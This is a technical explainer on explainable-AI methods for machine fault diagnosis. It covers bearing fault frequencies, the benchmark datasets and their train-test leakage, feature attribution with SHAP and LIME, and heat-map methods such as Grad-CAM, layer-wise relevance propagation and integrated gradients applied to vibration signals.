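# Explainable AI for fault diagnosis in industrial machinery: the methods used and what they achieve

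## How machine faults show in sensor data and how models diagnose them

Fault diagnosis means working out from measurements which part of a machine has failed and how, whereas fault detection establishes only that something is wrong. Maintenance engineers have long done both by listening to machines and reading plots of their vibration. Machine-learning models can now do much of the vibration analysis. A typical model takes in a fraction of a second of vibration data and returns a label such as "outer-race fault", without a reason for it. Explainable AI refers to methods that try to supply that reason.

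Late or wrong diagnoses are expensive. Unplanned stoppages take up between 5% and 20% of production time, according to studies collected in *A Systematic Review of Anomaly and Fault Detection Using Machine Learning* (Zaidi, Shenfield and colleagues, 2026). Bearing faults play a part in 40–50% of electric motor failures, according to figures from the engineers' association IEEE cited in *Hybrid Diagnostic Framework for Interpretable Bearing Fault Classification* (Saouli, Touba and Boudiaf, 2025). Bearings are also good for testing a model's explanations, because an engineer can compute in advance where in the signal a fault should appear.

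### From a damaged race to a line in a spectrum

A rolling bearing consists of two concentric rings, called races, with balls or rollers between them and a cage that keeps them evenly spaced. In most machines, the inner race turns with the shaft and the outer race stays fixed in the housing. If a flake of metal has come off one race, each ball or roller strikes the damaged spot as it passes. *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics*, a guide from the instrument maker Brüel & Kjær, explains that at constant speed the rate of these impacts depends only on the bearing's geometry.

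Each impact makes the surrounding metal ring at its natural frequencies, often a few thousand hertz, and the ringing fades until the next ball arrives. The resonance that the impact excites is called the carrier frequency, and the rate at which the impacts repeat is called the modulation frequency. The carrier frequency depends largely on the machine's structure and where the sensor is mounted. Engineers call their combined effect on each frequency the transfer function. The modulation frequency indicates which part is damaged.

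The formulas follow from how fast the cage turns. Let f_r be the shaft's rotation rate, n the number of balls, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the ball centres, and φ the angle at which the balls touch the races. The cage carries the balls round at (f_r/2)(1 − (d/D) cos φ), a little under half the shaft rate. All n balls pass a fixed point on the outer race once per turn of the cage, so the characteristic fault frequency for that race is

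outer-race frequency = (n/2) f_r (1 − (d/D) cos φ).

A point on the inner race turns with the shaft, and the balls pass it at the difference between the shaft's rate and the cage's. That changes one sign:

inner-race frequency = (n/2) f_r (1 + (d/D) cos φ).

The outer-race and inner-race fault frequencies always add up to n × f_r, which gives a quick check on published values. The drive-end bearing of the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) test rig, the source of the field's most popular dataset, has nine balls of 7.938 mm on a 39 mm circle and a contact angle of zero. At 30 turns per second, the formulas give about 107.5 Hz for the outer race and 162.5 Hz for the inner. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining vibration models, lists 107.55 and 162.45 Hz, but a footnote to its table gives the number of rolling elements as twelve. The listed frequencies add up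 to 270 Hz, which is nine times 30, whereas twelve balls would give 360 Hz. The error affects how the paper reads the healthy motor's spectrum, because it labels a strong 360 Hz line as n × f_r, which is 270 Hz with nine balls.

Real bearings also slip a little. The computed multipliers for the CWRU bearing are 3.585 and 5.415 times the shaft rate, while *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) reports that the measured lines seem to settle at 3.6 and 5.4. Shaft speed has a larger effect. CS-SHAP assumes 1,800 rpm at a load of 1 horsepower, but Case Western Reserve University's file table lists roughly 1,772 rpm for that load, which would move the outer-race line to about 105.9 Hz. An explanation that highlights a frequency a hertz or two away from the textbook value may still be correct.

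Engineers have three standard ways of making the impacts visible. The first is an ordinary spectrum, which shows how much energy the signal has at each frequency. An outer-race fault appears there as sidebands spaced 107.5 Hz apart on either side of a carrier frequency. Chen and colleagues' CS-SHAP paper places the carriers near 2.87 and 3.4 kHz for one CWRU outer-race recording. There may be little to see at 107.5 Hz itself. *Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearing Faults using Envelope Analysis*, from the test-rig maker SpectraQuest, explains that bearing faults carry very little energy and other vibration masks them.

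The envelope spectrum avoids this problem. Courrech and Gaudet, also of Brüel & Kjær, describe isolating the frequency band around the resonance, tracing the outline of the ringing with the Hilbert transform, and taking the spectrum of that outline. This removes the fast ringing and leaves peaks at the impact rate and its multiples. *A Fault Diagnosis Method of Bogie Axle Box Bearing* gives an example from a CWRU inner-race fault. Neither the raw signal nor its spectrum showed the fault directly. After cleaning and a related form of demodulation, the spectrum had a tall peak at 157.5 Hz, close to the computed fault frequency of 157.9 Hz, and another at twice that frequency.

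A spectrogram also shows how the spectrum changes over time. It is made by dividing the signal into short windows and computing a spectrum for each. The impacts appear as stripes in the carrier band, 9.3 milliseconds apart for the outer race at 30 Hz. To separate the stripes, the windows must be shorter than the gap between them, but windows that short blur neighbouring frequencies together. Spectrograms are important to explainable AI because they are pictures, so researchers can use image-recognition networks, and the tools for explaining them, largely unchanged.

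Other faults produce less regular patterns. Damage on the inner race passes through the loaded side of the bearing once per turn, so its impacts strengthen and weaken at the shaft rate. A damaged ball can hit both races, which gives two shocks per spin. In the CS-SHAP recordings, its modulation spreads across 0 to 200 Hz without a distinct line. The gear counterpart to the bearing frequencies is the rate at which teeth meet, which was 630 Hz in the gearbox that Chen and colleagues tested. Gear faults tend to appear as sidebands around this frequency or its multiples, spaced at the rotation rate of one of the two gears. Pumps can also develop cavitation and leaking seals. Much of a process plant has no formula for fault frequencies, and its faults appear as temperatures, pressures and flows that drift together.

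### From signal to label

A diagnostic system usually turns a recorded signal into a set of inputs and passes them to a classifier, which outputs a fault label. Systems differ mostly in their choice of inputs. In the older approach, an engineer chooses a few dozen features to compute, such as the signal's overall strength, its spikiness (kurtosis) or the height of the envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies. In the newer approach, a neural network receives the raw signal and finds its own features. Chen and colleagues' network in the CS-SHAP paper takes 2,000 consecutive readings as input. At CWRU's sampling rate, these cover a sixth of a second, during which a damaged outer race produces about 18 impacts.

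Whether a model takes computed features or raw signals as input strongly affects what an explanation can look like. Engineers can readily interpret a score attached to a named feature, but a single reading from a raw signal has no meaning by itself. Designs that mix the two approaches can produce features that are just as hard to interpret. Saouli and colleagues arrange 4,096 readings into a square grey image, pass it through a network trained to recognise photographs, and feed the most useful of the network's outputs to ordinary classifiers. They then compute feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the result. The system reached 100% accuracy on CWRU data, but the scores apply to outputs of the photograph network, and it is hard to see how a technician could use them.

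Models can detect faults without fault labels. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe models that learn normal operation and flag departures from it, and others that predict a machine's output and raise an alarm when the real output differs too much from the prediction. Identifying which fault has occurred normally requires labelled examples of each fault. These are scarce in industry because machines run without faults most of the time, and owners don't run them to failure just to collect data.

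### The public datasets, and what laboratory faults leave out

Researchers therefore rely on a handful of public recordings. One set, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), comes from a 2-horsepower motor with deliberately damaged bearings. According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, the experimenters used electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks, to make pits 0.007 to 0.040 inches across in the inner race, the outer race or a ball. They recorded each damaged bearing at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. Accelerometers on magnetic bases took 12,000 readings a second, and 48,000 for some drive-end faults, according to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures*. Most papers have a model sort the recordings into ten classes, one for healthy bearings and nine for the three fault types at three sizes each.

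The other commonly used datasets differ mainly in where the damage came from. The details below come from *Enhancing Reliability Through Interpretability*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024).

| Dataset | What it holds | Origin of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| CWRU | One motor; inner-race, outer-race and ball faults | Spark erosion |
| Paderborn University | 32 bearings, six of them healthy | 12 damaged artificially, 14 in accelerated lifetime tests |
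| IMS | Three long experiments with several bearings | Running until failure |
| XJTU-SY | 15 bearings under three operating conditions | Running until failure |
| Southeast University | Gear and bearing faults at two combinations of speed and load | Test-rig faults on a drivetrain simulator |

A spark-eroded pit is a single defect of known size in an otherwise sound bearing, and it is present from the start of the recording. Natural damage grows over time and is accompanied by wear elsewhere in the machine. It can spread along a race or affect both races at once, as in three of the Paderborn bearings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) notes that faulty recordings far outnumber healthy ones in CWRU, the reverse of the situation in a factory.

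A worse problem affects how nearly every accuracy figure in this literature should be read. CWRU has one healthy configuration and one physical bearing for each combination of fault type and size. If recordings of the same bearing end up in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the individual bearing rather than the fault. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which 40 of 41 CWRU studies were open to this kind of bias. It also examines 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by operating condition, such as load, and one gave no method. Most reported accuracies above 97%. In earlier experiments where no bearing appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy fell from near 100% to between 40% and 60%.

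That fall could also come from the smaller variety of bearings left for training, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. In a simulation of 48 bearings, the fault features alone allowed at most 90.3% accuracy, but a simple classifier exceeded that limit when tested on bearings it had trained on, because it had memorised them. A CWRU accuracy of 100% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about faults. Explanations might show what it learned instead, which is one of the better arguments for using them.

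### Kinds of explanation

The two main approaches are to explain a model after it has been trained (post-hoc) and to build one that is interpretable by design (also called "ante-hoc" or "intrinsic"). The best-known post-hoc methods are SHAP, which scores inputs using Shapley values (an average of an input's effect over all combinations of the others); LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction; and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from the internal feature maps of a convolutional network. A model that is interpretable by design has parts that are meant to be read directly, such as a short decision tree or a first layer that acts as a bank of filters with known frequencies. Either kind of explanation can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole.

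There are fair objections both to building interpretability into a model and to adding explanations afterwards. The CS-SHAP paper argues that building interpretability into a network restricts its structure and can reduce its accuracy. Chen and colleagues' survey argues that explanations added afterwards may not consistently reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. The loss of accuracy is difficult to test on the CWRU dataset, where the survey finds that many models are close to perfect and their scores barely differ.

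The survey's criticism concerns faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model really uses. Plausibility is how well it matches what an expert expects to see. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a heat map may highlight 107.5 Hz for an outer-race fault, as an engineer would expect, even though the model reached its answer from background hum. If the map highlights the hum instead, the engineer may dismiss it as nonsense even though it accurately shows what a bad model is using. Researchers in this field mostly check whether the highlighted features agree with expert knowledge, and that check by itself measures only plausibility.

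Most research on explainable fault diagnosis uses post-hoc methods. Of the 205 papers from 2017 to March 2024 in Chen and colleagues' survey, 175 came from searches for post-hoc methods and a little over 30 from searches for interpretable designs. The ratio probably overstates the gap, since interpretable designs are harder to search for because, unlike post-hoc methods, they lack established names. The literature has grown quickly, with 60 papers by the end of 2021 and another 129 in the following two years. Bearings were studied most often, ahead of gearboxes, motors and engines.

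The reviews do not quite agree on which method leads. *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and colleagues, 2026) finds that SHAP and other feature-importance scores are the most widely used across industry, while LIME is little adopted, partly because it scales poorly. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) ranks both SHAP and LIME as the leading methods. The 2024 survey treats Grad-CAM as central for rotating machinery. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of data, since feature-importance scores suit tables of named variables and heat maps like Grad-CAM's suit spectrograms.

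### What an explanation could change

An explanation can be faithful and plausible without changing the fault label or the repair. It could do more in three ways.

An explanation of a model's output could locate the fault. If a classifier has already labelled the fault "outer race", highlighting the outer-race frequency adds confidence at most. An explanation is more useful when the model only detects faults and an alarm covers a plant with dozens of sensors, though it may still stop short of a diagnosis. In an example from Maged and colleagues' 2024 review, a monitoring system flags an overheating machine tool and the explanation highlights the temperature reading, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle is to blame. The test of such an explanation is whether the highlighted sensor or frequency belongs to the part that failed.

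If attributions show that a network recognises individual bearings or the hum of one test rig, its developers can collect different data, remove the offending input or retrain the model. The corrected model also has to do better on machines that were not in its training data, because the original already scored near 100% on familiar ones.

An explanation could also change what a person decides. Users who don't trust a diagnosis have to cross-check it, which costs money, according to the CS-SHAP paper. According to the tool-wear paper, the scores and plots are currently made for developers and data scientists, and turning one into a recommendation to replace a tool takes expertise that many workshops lack. More trust isn't always better. A plant needs appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and a convincing picture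 next to a wrong label could easily make that worse. Only experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanation, on cases that include the model's mistakes, can show whether it helps.

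## Scoring computed features with SHAP and LIME

Diagnostic systems that use computed features turn each stretch of vibration into one row of a table, with one column per feature. An explanation can then be a list of scores, one per column. Among the features, the root mean square (RMS) measures the vibration's overall strength. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the readings' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for noise with a bell-shaped distribution and higher for spiky signals. Skewness, which uses third powers, measures whether the signal swings further to one side than the other. The shape factor is the RMS divided by the mean absolute reading, and band energies record how much energy falls in each range of frequencies.

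### Dividing a fault score among the features

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for one recording and its average output. Let N be the set of all n features, S any group of them that leaves out feature i, and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

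φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i is added to the group S. A feature's score is therefore its average effect over every order in which the features could become known.

A model with two features, kurtosis and RMS, might give a fault score of 0.2 with neither known, 0.6 with kurtosis alone, 0.5 with RMS alone and 0.9 with both. Kurtosis adds 0.4 whether it is added first (0.2 to 0.6) or second (0.5 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is 0.4. RMS adds 0.3 either way, so its value is 0.3. Shapley values always sum to the total change in score, which here is the 0.7 rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

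The order in which features are added matters when they overlap. If the score with both features were only 0.7, kurtosis would add 0.4 when it came first and 0.2 when it came second, so it would get the average, 0.3. RMS would get 0.2.

A trained classifier can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in absent features with values from a set of background recordings. To find the output with only kurtosis known, it keeps this recording's kurtosis, substitutes the RMS of each background recording in turn, and averages the model's outputs. With every feature absent, the result is the model's average output over the background, known as the base value. The dataset in *Explainable AI for Machine Fault Diagnosis* (Brusa, Cibrario and colleagues, 2023) had three about equally common classes, so the base value was about 0.34. For one recording, the feature scores raised this to 0.40.

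What the scores mean depends on the background recordings. If these are all healthy, the scores account for how the machine differs from a healthy one, but if they include every class, the comparison is with an average recording, which may itself come from a damaged bearing. Vibration also usually strengthens as a machine runs faster, so RMS may score highly because of speed alone if the background recordings are slow. A technician can't tell from a bar chart of the scores which background was used or whether speed affected them.

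Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation because n features form 2^n groups. For 23 features that is about 8.4 million groups, each needing an average over the background data. *EEG-MSAF* (2025), a paper on brain recordings, describes the two usual ways to reduce the work. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values without going through every group. Kernel SHAP works with any model, but it samples the groups and estimates the scores by regression. Even TreeSHAP can be slow on random forests, which combine many trees, so *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* (2025), a study of air density at high altitude, ran it in parallel. With sampling, the same input can get slightly different scores on each run, as *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* points out.

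### LIME and partial dependence

In their 2024 review, Maged and colleagues set out how LIME builds its simple model around a single recording:

1. Take the recording's row of features, x, and make many altered copies, z, by adding noise.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and note its fault score.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
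4. Fit a linear model to the scores, with the heaviest copies counting most. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A LIME coefficient for kurtosis gives how quickly the fault score rises with kurtosis near the recording being explained, while a SHAP value gives how much the recording's kurtosis raises or lowers its score relative to the average score. If the classifier is linear and multiplies kurtosis by w, LIME recovers w, and the SHAP value is w times the difference between the recording's kurtosis and the average kurtosis. A recording with average kurtosis therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for that feature, even if w is large.

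Kernel SHAP is a LIME-style regression with a particular weighting. *An Explainable AI-Based Fault Diagnosis Model for Bearings* (Hasan, Sohaib and Kim, 2021) gives the formula. With M features in all, a group of s features gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. Groups that contain almost none or almost all of the features get the largest weights.

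LIME's results depend on σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood and has no natural value. A wide neighbourhood includes regions where the classifier behaves differently, while a narrow one leaves few useful copies. The noise can also produce combinations of feature values that no real signal could have. For example, a signal's RMS never exceeds its peak, but adding noise to each separately can easily make it do so, and the classifier's output for such a row has no bearing on any real machine. SHAP has the same problem when it combines features from different recordings.

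A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for kurtosis, the software sets kurtosis to the same value in every record, keeps the other features unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. The curve might stay flat up to some level and then jump, a pattern that a list of scores wouldn't show. But the plot can't explain why a particular bearing got its label, and the averaging can hide opposite effects. If higher kurtosis raises the fault score at low speed and lowers it at high speed, the curve may be nearly flat. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each record.

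### Using the scores to choose features

Developers can also use SHAP scores to rank features over a whole dataset and drop the low-ranked ones. They can then test the ranking by training a new model on the remaining features and checking that it performs about as well as the original.

Brusa and colleagues tried this on large industrial bearings, 360 mm across, in a test rig in Turin. They cut pits 2 mm wide into the inner or outer race and recorded 90 one-minute signals, covering three bearing conditions, three loads and ten speeds. They computed 23 features from each 0.4-second segment and used them to train two models: a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes, and a nearest-neighbour model, which assigns the label of the most similar training example.

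Skewness had by far the highest SHAP scores in both the support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour model, and high skewness made an outer-race prediction less likely. The shape factor helped to separate inner-race from outer-race damage. The researchers retrained both models on the five features that ranked near the top for each, and repeated the comparison on 100 random samples of the data. The support vector machine lost about 1% in accuracy and the nearest-neighbour model improved, with both staying above 98.5%.

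These figures are weaker evidence than they look because, as in many CWRU studies, the training and test data were not independent. Segments of the same one-minute recording could fall in both, which especially helps a nearest-neighbour model. The skewness result also may not transfer to other machines. Turning an accelerometer round reverses the sign of its readings and of their skewness, so the link between high skewness and the absence of an outer-race fault could depend on how the sensor was mounted on this rig.

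Brusa and colleagues also left the comparison of SHAP with common feature selection methods to future work. Without that comparison, the result shows that five features are enough, but not that SHAP is a good way to find them. The smaller models saved no time overall because computing the SHAP values took so long.

In the 2021 study, Hasan and colleagues used another method, Boruta, for most of the feature selection. Boruta adds shuffled copies of every feature to the table, trains a random forest, and keeps the features that are more useful than the best shuffled copy. They computed 20 features from a time-frequency transform of each signal, ran Boruta, and removed features whose rank correlation with another exceeded 0.9. They then used a nearest-neighbour model for the diagnosis and kernel SHAP to score the remaining features.

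On CWRU data with four classes, the model reached 100% accuracy at each of three loads. On the researchers' own rig, it reached 96.1–97.4% at 300, 400 and 500 rpm. The researchers then kept only two features per rig, trained the model at one load or speed and tested it at the others. Accuracy was 100% on CWRU and 97.0–98.2% on their rig.

SHAP played only a small part in selecting the features. Four features had survived at all three CWRU loads, and the SHAP scores narrowed them to two. On the other rig, only two had survived at all three speeds, so no further selection was needed. The final pairs for the two rigs had no feature in common, which suggests that the selection needs to be repeated for every machine. The CWRU test also changed the load but not the bearings, so the model may have memorised the bearings, a problem Vieira and colleagues later described. Hasan and colleagues compared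 their accuracy with that of other published systems, but did not compare SHAP with an ordinary selection method on the same data.

In *A Two-Stage Interpretable Fault Diagnosis Approach for Bearings Based on EBM*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) selected features with an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up one learned curve per feature plus a few terms for pairs of features. On the Southeast University data, with five bearing conditions and 23 features, accuracy rose from 53.41% with the best single feature to 92.49% with the best five. A sixth feature added 0.11 points. The study also included a low baseline of five randomly drawn sets of five features, which scored between 82.00% and 90.84%.

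The best random draw came within two points of the careful selection. Vibration features overlap so much that many small sets are good enough, which makes Brusa and colleagues' result less surprising. Zheng and colleagues used SHAP only afterwards, to interpret a random forest that corrected the first model's errors. They did not compare their selection with any standard method.

The choice of the signal's mean as one of the five features is also odd, because the mean should be close to zero for a housing that vibrates in place. If it helps to identify faults, it probably reflects a sensor offset that differed between recordings. The random split would have hidden this, because neighbouring windows shared half their readings and one could be in the training set while the other was in the test set.

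SHAP has been compared directly with other feature-selection methods outside bearing diagnosis. For warped parts in 3D printing, *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection* (2026) compares a SHAP ranking with one based on mutual information, a standard measure of how much a feature reveals about the label. The two top-five lists had no feature in common. They overlapped more as they grew longer, as any two rankings of the same features eventually must. The tool-wear researchers compared mutual information with two other ordinary methods, but not with SHAP. SHAP's value as a selection method in bearing diagnosis is therefore mostly untested.

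### Features that carry the same information

*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of how overlapping features affect a ranking. The study monitored a rotary valve in an Irish dairy plant with a three-axis vibration sensor. The researchers had no independent record of the valve's condition, so they labelled a reading anomalous whenever the combined RMS of the three axes was 0.5 or less. The right answer for the ranking is therefore known, because the label depends on the combined RMS alone.

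Their explainable boosting machine classified all 258 test records correctly, which is expected because its inputs included the combined value that determines the label. However, its importance ranking assigned a large share of the importance to the RMS of the vertical axis. The axis readings correlate with the combined value at 0.94 to 0.98, and the training procedure spreads importance across correlated inputs. The ranking may be perfectly faithful to the model, which does use both columns, and still mislead anyone who wants to know what makes a reading anomalous.

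SHAP scores have the same weakness. If two features are identical and the model uses them equally, each gets half the credit, so each of five near-duplicates can rank below a feature that matters less than the five combined. This may have helped skewness reach the top of Brusa and colleagues' ranking, since it was their only measure of the waveform's asymmetry, while several features measured amplitude. The support vector machine's top nine features included both the standard deviation and the RMS, which were nearly equal because the recording equipment had removed any constant offset.

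One remedy is to draw the absent features only from background recordings that resemble the one being explained. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can assign importance to a feature the model ignores if that feature predicts one the model uses. Hasan and colleagues use a simpler remedy, removing near-duplicate features, but the feature that remains then represents its whole group. The tool-wear study replaces one feature at a time with its training average and records how much the output changes. This can make both features in a duplicate pair look unimportant, because when one is replaced, the other still supplies the information.

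Feature rankings also change with the classifier. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) compared models that detect shading on solar panels. The same input ranked first for four models, third for the nearest-neighbour model and fourth for a neural network. The sizes of the scores weren't comparable across models either, because some SHAP scores were in probabilities and others in log-odds.

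### What "high kurtosis contributed most" means to a technician

Suppose the software labels a bearing "outer-race fault" and reports that high kurtosis contributed most. The technician can infer that, for this recording and relative to this background data, kurtosis raised the model's score for that label more than any other feature did. High kurtosis means the signal is spiky, which is consistent with impacts on a damaged spot in the bearing, but loose parts or electrical interference can also produce spikes.

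Kurtosis can't show which part is damaged because it ignores the order of the readings. Shuffling a signal's readings would leave its kurtosis unchanged but destroy the regular impacts that distinguish an outer-race fault from an inner-race one. The same is true of RMS, skewness and the shape factor. *Parametric Generalized Adaptive Moment Features (PG-AMF) for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which kurtosis-based indicators tracked a bearing's decline well but were worse at telling inner-race damage from damage to several parts.

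*Multi-Source Aero-Engine Fault Diagnosis Using Explainable Boosted Tree with Spatiotemporal Attention* presents its SHAP scores as support for locating a fault's root cause. For slight inner-ring wear, the leading features are one closely related to kurtosis, with a SHAP value of 0.85, and the iron content of the oil, with 0.78. Both make physical sense for a worn bearing. But the signal spikes that raise kurtosis can come from many kinds of impact, and iron can come from many steel parts, so the inner-ring location is given by the model's label, not by the explanation.

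Mhapsekar and colleagues point out that only an experiment that removes a feature can show whether accuracy depends on it, so a high score for kurtosis doesn't mean that the model needs it. The score is also no evidence that the diagnosis is right, because SHAP values add up in the same way for a wrong label.

An explanation is more useful when the features refer to parts of the machine. If the top feature is high kurtosis, the technician still has to open the envelope spectrum to find out which part is producing the impacts. Vieira and colleagues include features computed at the bearing's fault frequencies, which are calculated from the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. If the top feature were the height of the envelope spectrum at 107.5 Hz, the technician could look for that peak and its multiples. Chen and colleagues' CS-SHAP scores the frequencies directly.

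## Heat maps and attribution on vibration signals

Some networks take consecutive vibration readings or the pixels of a spectrogram as input, rather than computed features such as kurtosis or RMS. An explanation then has to divide the fault score among those readings or pixels. Researchers mostly do this with SHAP or with one of three methods best known from image recognition: Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients.

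### Tracing a fault score back to the input

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. Each filter produces a feature map, a record of how strongly it responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the maps of the last convolutional layer in three steps:

1. For each map k, average the gradient of the fault score y over all Z positions: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂y/∂A_k,i, where A_k,i is the value of map k at position i. A positive α_k means that a stronger response from filter k raises the score.
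2. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results: Σ_k α_k A_k.
3. Set negative values to zero, which leaves the positions that count in favour of the fault.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question when they left out the third step. However, this step also prevents a map from showing evidence against a fault.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, measuring 14 by 14 in common image networks. The vibration network that Chen and colleagues explain in the CS-SHAP paper shrinks 2,000 readings to 13 positions before its last convolution. Each position then covers about 154 readings, or 12.8 milliseconds at 12,000 readings a second, while impacts from the damaged CWRU outer race come every 9.3 milliseconds. A map at that depth can't separate one impact from the next. Software usually interpolates the few values smoothly over the whole signal,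 and Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* that this can produce heat maps that look plausible but are unfaithful.

A Grad-CAM heat map highlights stretches of time if the network's input is a raw signal, and patches of time and frequency if it is a spectrogram. Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, trained a network on vibration spectra, so their heat map highlights frequencies, which an engineer can compare with the computed fault frequencies. They needed no recordings of real faults for training because they added artificial fault patterns to the machine's ordinary signal. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection*, also used spectra when comparing Grad-CAM with two other methods. Neither approach helps with a network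 already trained on raw signals.

Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps the negative evidence. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the network's output as a quantity of relevance and pass it backwards, one layer at a time. If unit i feeds the amount z_ij (its activation times the connection weight) into unit j, it receives

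R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_h z_hj ) R_j.

Suppose a unit has relevance 0.8 and its two inputs feed it 3 and −1. The inputs sum to 2, so the first receives 3/2 of 0.8, which is 1.2, and the second receives −0.4. The total is still 0.8. Repeating the rule down to the input gives every reading a score, which is positive for evidence of the fault and negative for evidence against it. The scores add up to the network's output.

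Scores that add up to the right total aren't necessarily meaningful. Bach and colleagues give a rule that preserves the total but assigns every input the same sign, which is rarely realistic. They define the method as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so a user has to choose one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also object that two networks with identical outputs for every possible input can get different relevance scores because their internal wiring differs.

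Their alternative, integrated gradients, depends only on what the network computes. For a signal x, a baseline signal x′ and a fault score F, the score of reading i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The software fades the signal in from the baseline, computes gradients along the way (20 to 300 network calls), averages them, and multiplies the average by the difference between signal and baseline. The fading is needed because a confident network is often saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit for the rise. The average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct credit of 1. Integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the network's output for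 the signal minus its output for the baseline.

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. The equivalent for vibration is a signal of zeros, which no running machine produces. When comparing integrated gradients with SHAP, Tang and colleagues recommend a reference from healthy operation at the same speed and load. This is a problem with raw signals because two healthy recordings start at different shaft angles and so differ at nearly every reading.

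Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which sets out new conditions under which the method is unique. Well-founded methods can still disagree. If a score equals the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from zero to 1 while the second rises from zero to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally.

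The choice of method also changes the heat map on real machines. *Fault Detection in Induction Machines Using Learning Models* (2025) tried several methods on images of motor spectra. Plain gradients gave a consistent pattern across images of the same fault, but LIME and integrated gradients did not. Consistent maps are easier to read, but consistency is poor evidence of faithfulness because the network may rely on different parts of different images.

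### Why scores over time say little

For a raw signal, each of these methods produces a curve over time. At best, its peaks coincide with the impacts. This shows an engineer that the network responds to impacts, as expected for a bearing fault, but the engineer still has to measure the spacing of the peaks to find the damaged part. For the CWRU bearing at 30 turns per second, the spacing is 9.3 milliseconds for an outer race fault and 6.2 milliseconds for an inner race fault.

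Noise often hides the impacts, and their timing differs between recordings because each recording starts at an arbitrary point in the shaft's rotation. Averaging the curves over many recordings therefore blurs the peaks.

The problem persists even when the signal is clean and the network is fully understood. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a network by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One filter passes only the slow waves, another passes only the fast ones, and the network averages the positive part of each filter's output. Integrated gradients over time highlighted regularly spaced points along the wave but didn't show why those points mattered. Over frequency, the same method highlighted only the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component, which matches how the network separates the waves.

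Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) compared relevance over time with relevance over frequency in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. They trained a small network to report which of four frequencies were present in a mixture of waves, which it did with 99.9% accuracy. Relevance over time was spread almost evenly along the signal. Over frequency, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the four frequencies that mattered, falling to 80% when the signals were noisy.

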